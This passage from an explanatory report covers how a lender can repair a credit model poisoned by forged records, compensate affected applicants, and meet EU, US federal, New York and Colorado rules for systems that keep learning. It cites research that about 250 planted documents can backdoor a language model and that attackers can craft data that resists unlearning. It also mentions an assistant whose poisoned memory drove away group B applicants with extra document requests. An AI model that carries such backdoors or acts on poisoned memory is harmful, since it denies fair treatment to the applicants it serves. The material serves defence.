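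Retraining without the suspect records keeps what the model learned from genuine ones. It works if the lender has found all the poisoned records, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that any that remain can put a backdoor into the new model. If an attacker plants 1,500 documents in a language model's training text and the operator finds 80% of them, the 300 left are still more than the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Partial removal helps more against a simple shift in group B's records. If the lender finds 80 of 100 false refusals, the 20 left lower the group's recorded approval rate by only about one percentage point.

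Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to try to remove the influence of chosen records. The evidence on whether this removes poisoning is discouraging. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which proposes a way to trace and unlearn poisoned records, cites work by Pawelczyk and co-authors from the same year on the difficulties that arise when the operator hasn't identified all the manipulated data.

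Unlearning can fail even when the operator has identified all the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers under the assumption that every poisoned image was known. Success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

Schoepf and Foster report a method for cases where the operator has found only some of the poisoned data. It removed backdoors better than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But attackers can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that they can supply data designed to be slow to unlearn, which erodes unlearning's speed advantage over retraining. The lender has little reason to take these risks because its scoring model is small enough to retrain.

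The lender can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how it uses the scores, for example by lowering the cutoff for group B. This can close the approval gap within a day, but it may not help the people the attack harmed. If the poisoned model gives very low scores to everyone in group B with a particular profile, a lower cutoff will mostly approve other applicants. Adjusting the cutoff also leaves any backdoor in place.

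Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, instead transform applicants' data before it reaches the model. They train the transformation to minimise

w × prediction error + (1 − w) × difference between the groups' scores,

where w sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. If the applicants change, the operator retrains only the transformation. Huang and colleagues designed this for drift and new fairness requirements, and a poisoned model would remain poisoned underneath. For the lender, either adjustment is best as a temporary measure until a retrained model passes the release test. It should base the adjustment on verified records, because forged ones would distort this too.

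### What the lender must have stored

Rolling back requires more than a copy of the model.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Every version's parameters, thresholds and corrections | An old model with new thresholds makes different decisions |
| The code that prepares the inputs | An old model may misread data in a new format |
| Each version's training records, with their sources | The lender has to find a version the poisoned records never reached |
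| Training settings and random seeds | Retraining can then isolate the effect of removing records |
| Dated copies of the assistant's notes and documents | Restoring the model leaves poisoned memory in place |
| Each application, the decision and the version number | The lender has to find the people affected |

A system that updates after every record has no earlier version to restore unless the operator saves one. An operator who saves a copy every night and learns that an attack began on Tuesday afternoon can restore Monday night's copy and replay the genuine records that have arrived since. The copies should be inaccessible to anyone who can change the live system.

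### People who already have a decision

Repairing the model does not change the decisions it has already made. Suppose the lender used the poisoned version for three months and now reruns the applications from that period through the repaired model. In group B, the repaired model approves 90 applications that the poisoned version refused and refuses 15 that it approved.

The lender should contact the 90 refused applicants and offer them a new decision. A loan officer should check each case, because the repaired model can also be wrong, and confirm that the applicant can still afford the loan. If the lender reported the refusals to a credit agency or used them as training data, it should correct those records. It should let the 15 borrowers keep their loans, unless they took part in the fraud, and offer help early if they struggle to repay.

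Some of those refused will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. Someone who borrowed $5,000 for a year at 20% interest instead of 10%, and repaid it all at the end, paid about $500 more. The lender that refused them could compensate them for that.

Rerunning applications finds only people who completed one. If the assistant had learned to ask everyone in group B for extra documents, those who gave up would appear only in the records of unfinished applications. The lender should invite them to apply again, without the extra documents.

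## Meeting legal requirements for systems that change

If the lender operates in the European Union, the law will require some of its tests, limits and records. In the United States, the rules vary by industry and place, and in 2026 Colorado and a federal regulator both relaxed theirs.

### EU duties for high-risk systems that keep learning

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the lender's scoring model. The Act does not class systems that detect financial fraud as high-risk, although a fraud detector may learn faster than any credit model. A lender that builds a model for its own use counts as the model's provider, and providers carry most of the duties.

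Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of one of the Act's main provisions, covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. The provider must remove the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect the data it receives later, or reduce that risk "as far as possible", and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. This plausibly covers the self-employed applicants whom the lender always refuses. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy, but lending to a random sample of refused applicants could be one.

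Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The phrase "third parties" fits a broker who forges applications better than an employee who leaves out or relabels records, since an employee is not obviously a third party.

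Neither paragraph sets a maximum fairness gap. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and take steps against it, but it sets no numerical limit either. Article 15 requires a system's accuracy and robustness to stay consistent throughout its life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness can include coping with changes in the population, even those caused by the system's own outputs. But when the local employer closed, the lender's approval gap doubled while its error rates stayed the same, so checking only that error rates were consistent would have missed the change.

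Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of the monitoring rules, includes a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) that describes monitoring as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. The provider needs a written monitoring plan, but the article doesn't specify how often to test or how large a gap to look for. The lender's plan could include an anytime-valid test of the approval gap.

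### When retraining needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European research centre on regulation, gives the legal definition. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

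The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an explicit exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which clearly covers an online learner, but perhaps not a lender's model that staff retrain every quarter. The lender could still rely on the general definition, which excludes any change it foresaw and planned.

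In the first assessment, the lender should therefore describe its retraining, including the data sources, the training method, the release test and the largest approval gap it will accept. The rules would then probably apply as follows.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Planned retraining that keeps the gap within the documented limit of 5 points | No |
| The same retraining, but the released version has a gap of 6 points | Probably, because the lender planned only for changes within the limit |
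| Retraining that the first assessment did not mention | Only if it affects compliance, which is hard to judge for a small change in the gap |
| A lower cutoff score that the assessment did not mention | Unclear |
| An unplanned new kind of data, such as phone records | Probably |
| Use of the model to select job applicants | Yes, because its purpose has changed |

CERRE discusses similar cases involving a hiring tool. In one, the employer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the shortlist cutoff without changing any code or training data. CERRE presents both as ambiguous. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

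The lender planned to retrain on brokers' records, but not on forged ones. Forged records can push the model past the documented limits without the lender's knowledge, and the lender can then no longer call the change planned. If the model stays within the limits, the lender needs no new assessment and has to rely on its measures against poisoning to find the problem.

A planned change to one system can also disturb others. In CERRE's example, a hospital's surgical risk score feeds two other tools, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that detects deterioration after surgery. The provider recalibrates the score under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other tools now receive scores outside the range their makers used to validate those tools. If the lender also uses its scores to set interest rates, it should test the rates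 each group receives whenever it retrains.

One weakness of the exception for planned changes is that providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The lender would therefore set the limits within which it could later change the system without a new assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. A limit of 15 points would cover almost any retraining, although the lender might struggle to reconcile so wide a limit with its duty to act against bias.

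### When the EU rules apply

None of these duties applies to the lender yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which the National Law Review confirms include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

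The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems (such as Article 15), and the duties of providers and deployers (organisations that use a system). It does not cover Articles 43 and 72, but they have little practical effect until the rest applies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, which leaves providers three months to use it.

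The Act will apply to systems already in use on the new date only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the lender's existing model will never have had an initial assessment, so it is unclear how the lender could show that it had planned the model's retraining in one. The rule also gives operators a reason to release systems before December 2027 and then leave their design alone, even if the systems become less fair.

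### Using sensitive data to detect bias in the EU

EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender that compares men with women needs no special permission, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

The Omnibus moved the AI Act's permission to use special categories into a new Article 4a, which already applies. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

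- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
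- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The Omnibus also extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, especially where outputs influence later inputs. It does not require them to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

Two of the conditions cause problems for a system that keeps changing. If the lender deletes group data after correcting a bias, it can't later compare a new version with an old one on the same applicants. The lender could argue that detecting bias is a continuing task, but the article doesn't settle the point. The ban on access by other parties also complicates outside audits, because an auditor might have to send its code to the lender and receive only the totals for each group.

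### Pre-approved changes to medical devices in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but it has detailed rules for medical software that changes. Manufacturers generally need a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before significantly changing a device. In April 2019, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. A manufacturer would state what it expected to change and how it would control the risks.

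In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and now publishes a version dated August 2025. The final text stayed close to the earlier draft, but Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that it covers all AI-enabled device software, not only machine learning.

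Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan describes the changes, the methods for making them, and their impact. The lender does not need one, but its retraining shows what a plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | What it sets out | A version for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Quarterly retraining on new repayment records |
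| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | Verified test applicants, a limit on the gap, and a named person who approves release |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | The effect on group B of each update and of a year's updates combined |

The combined assessment matters because a series of acceptable updates can add up to a decline. The guidance as issued in 2024 recommends using data that represent the patients who will use the device, and treats unintended bias as a risk to assess. It sets no maximum gap in performance between groups, so one manufacturer might promise that the device's sensitivity will not fall by more than 2 points in any group, while another promises only an overall figure. A manufacturer can't approve its own limits, as the lender in the EU can, so the FDA's reviewers have to decide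 whether the promise is enough.

The guidance allows plans for automatic updates as well as for changes that people release, so having a plan doesn't mean that a device changes by itself. It is uncertain whether any authorised device yet learns without a person releasing each version.

### Yearly audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City requires bias audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, under a law summarised in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

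The law doesn't cover lending, but the lender's example shows how much such an audit could miss. The lender starts with approval rates of 57% and 60%, a ratio of 0.95. If an update nine months later changed the rates to 55% and 61%, the gap would be 6 points. But an audit that pooled the year's decisions would find average rates of 56.5% and 60.25%, with a ratio of 0.94 and a gap of 3.75 points, which is within the lender's tolerance. Even the updated version alone would have a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 that the US employment guideline treats as acceptable.

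The law limits the age of the audit but not the number of updates, so an employer could retrain its tool every month between audits. The law also doesn't specify how much a tool can change before it counts as a different one.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city department rarely looked for violations on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

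### Credit decisions in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have given operators a continuing duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, with an exception for planned learning much like the EU's. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

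The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law applies to financial services and that companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. The law replaces the earlier act's internal governance requirements with transparency requirements and consumer rights. An applicant may therefore learn why the lender turned them down, but that explanation can't show that approvals have fallen across group B.

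Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by the same date (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

### Federal policy on disparate impact

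The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. For decades, its implementing regulation recognised both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from the regulation.

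The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects that the rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may reject the bureau's reading of the Act.

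The change matters for continuously learning systems because fairness drift is usually unintended. If a routine update widens the lender's gap from 3 points to 6, the CFPB would no longer treat the gap alone as evidence of a violation. State law may still apply. For home loans, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute, allows disparate impact claims.

Some repairs carry more legal risk than the drift they correct. If group B is a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, a lower cutoff for that group alone treats applicants differently because of their group, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits. Removing poisoned records and retraining on the rest doesn't raise that problem. Federal rules also generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex for loans other than mortgages, so many US lenders have to infer group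 membership, which introduces errors.

### What each approach would catch

These laws take three approaches: a yearly audit, advance approval of changes, and a continuing duty to monitor and correct. The table applies each approach to problems the lender has faced, assuming it covers lending and the lender complies.

| Problem at the lender | Yearly audit | Pre-approved changes | Continuing duty |
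|---|---|---|---|
| An update widens the gap to 6 points | Up to a year late, or later if the audit pools old decisions | Before release, if the plan limits the gap | Eventually, but a gap this close to the tolerance can take 20 months to confirm |
| A poisoned model refuses everyone in group B | Up to a year late | Before release, if the test records are genuine | Within days |
| A local employer closes and the gap widens | At a later audit | Missed, because the system has not changed | Yes, at a speed that depends on the gap |
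| The lender never learns whether refused applicants would repay | Missed, because the audit compares only selection rates | Only if the plan requires data on refused applicants | Yes, if the duty covers feedback loops |
| The assistant drives away group B applicants with extra requests | Missed, because the approval rate stays at 57% | Only if the plan covers the assistant's memory | Only if the lender monitors unfinished applications |

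The delay between yearly audits does the most harm when the failure is severe. If the poisoned model went live a month after an audit, it could refuse 6,270 people whom the lender would otherwise have approved (570 a month for 11 months) before the next audit. But a yearly audit can work well for detecting small, lasting gaps. The margin of error for a full year of decisions is 0.9 points, so an audit would probably detect that a gap that stayed at 6 points all year was above the tolerance of 5.

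Approval in advance works best against bad updates, and a continuing duty works best against changes in the population. The AI Act combines the two, so of these laws, its design best suits the lender's problems. Its main disadvantage is that the lender assesses its own model. An independent yearly audit could check the limits the lender chose and whether it kept to them.

### Objections about cost and vagueness

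Legislators have already changed these laws because of compliance costs. Critics of Colorado's 2024 Act complained about its breadth, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about compliance, according to Byte Back (2026). The EU said it postponed its requirements because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected.

Supporters of the rules can reply that planned retraining needs no new assessment, and that even a substantial modification doesn't always require repeating the whole assessment. CERRE cites EU product guidance that doesn't require providers to repeat tests on aspects a change doesn't affect. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use simplified documentation. And the lender needs to do much of the work anyway, such as testing releases and storing versions, to find and repair failures.

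This reply is weaker for small operators, because simpler forms don't supply more data. The lender in the earlier example needed three months of applicants to show that an update stayed within its limit. A lender a tenth of the size would need thirty months. If the law demanded that level of proof for every update, the smaller lender might lock its model, which would then drift as its applicants changed.

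The complaint about vagueness is also partly justified. The lender can't tell from phrases such as "as far as possible" whether a gap of 4 points is acceptable. CERRE proposes guidelines with criteria, lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and numerical thresholds where feasible. It cites EU guidance on medical software, which provides examples and a flowchart. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from clearer limits, supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, though CERRE says they aren't responsible for its content.

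Because fairness measures can conflict, a law that set one measure and tolerance for every system would rule out others that may suit some uses better. But if the law leaves the choice open, an operator can pick whichever measure makes its system look best. Requiring operators to name the measure and tolerance before they see any results, and to justify both to someone outside the company, would limit that freedom while still allowing a lender and a hospital to use different tolerances.
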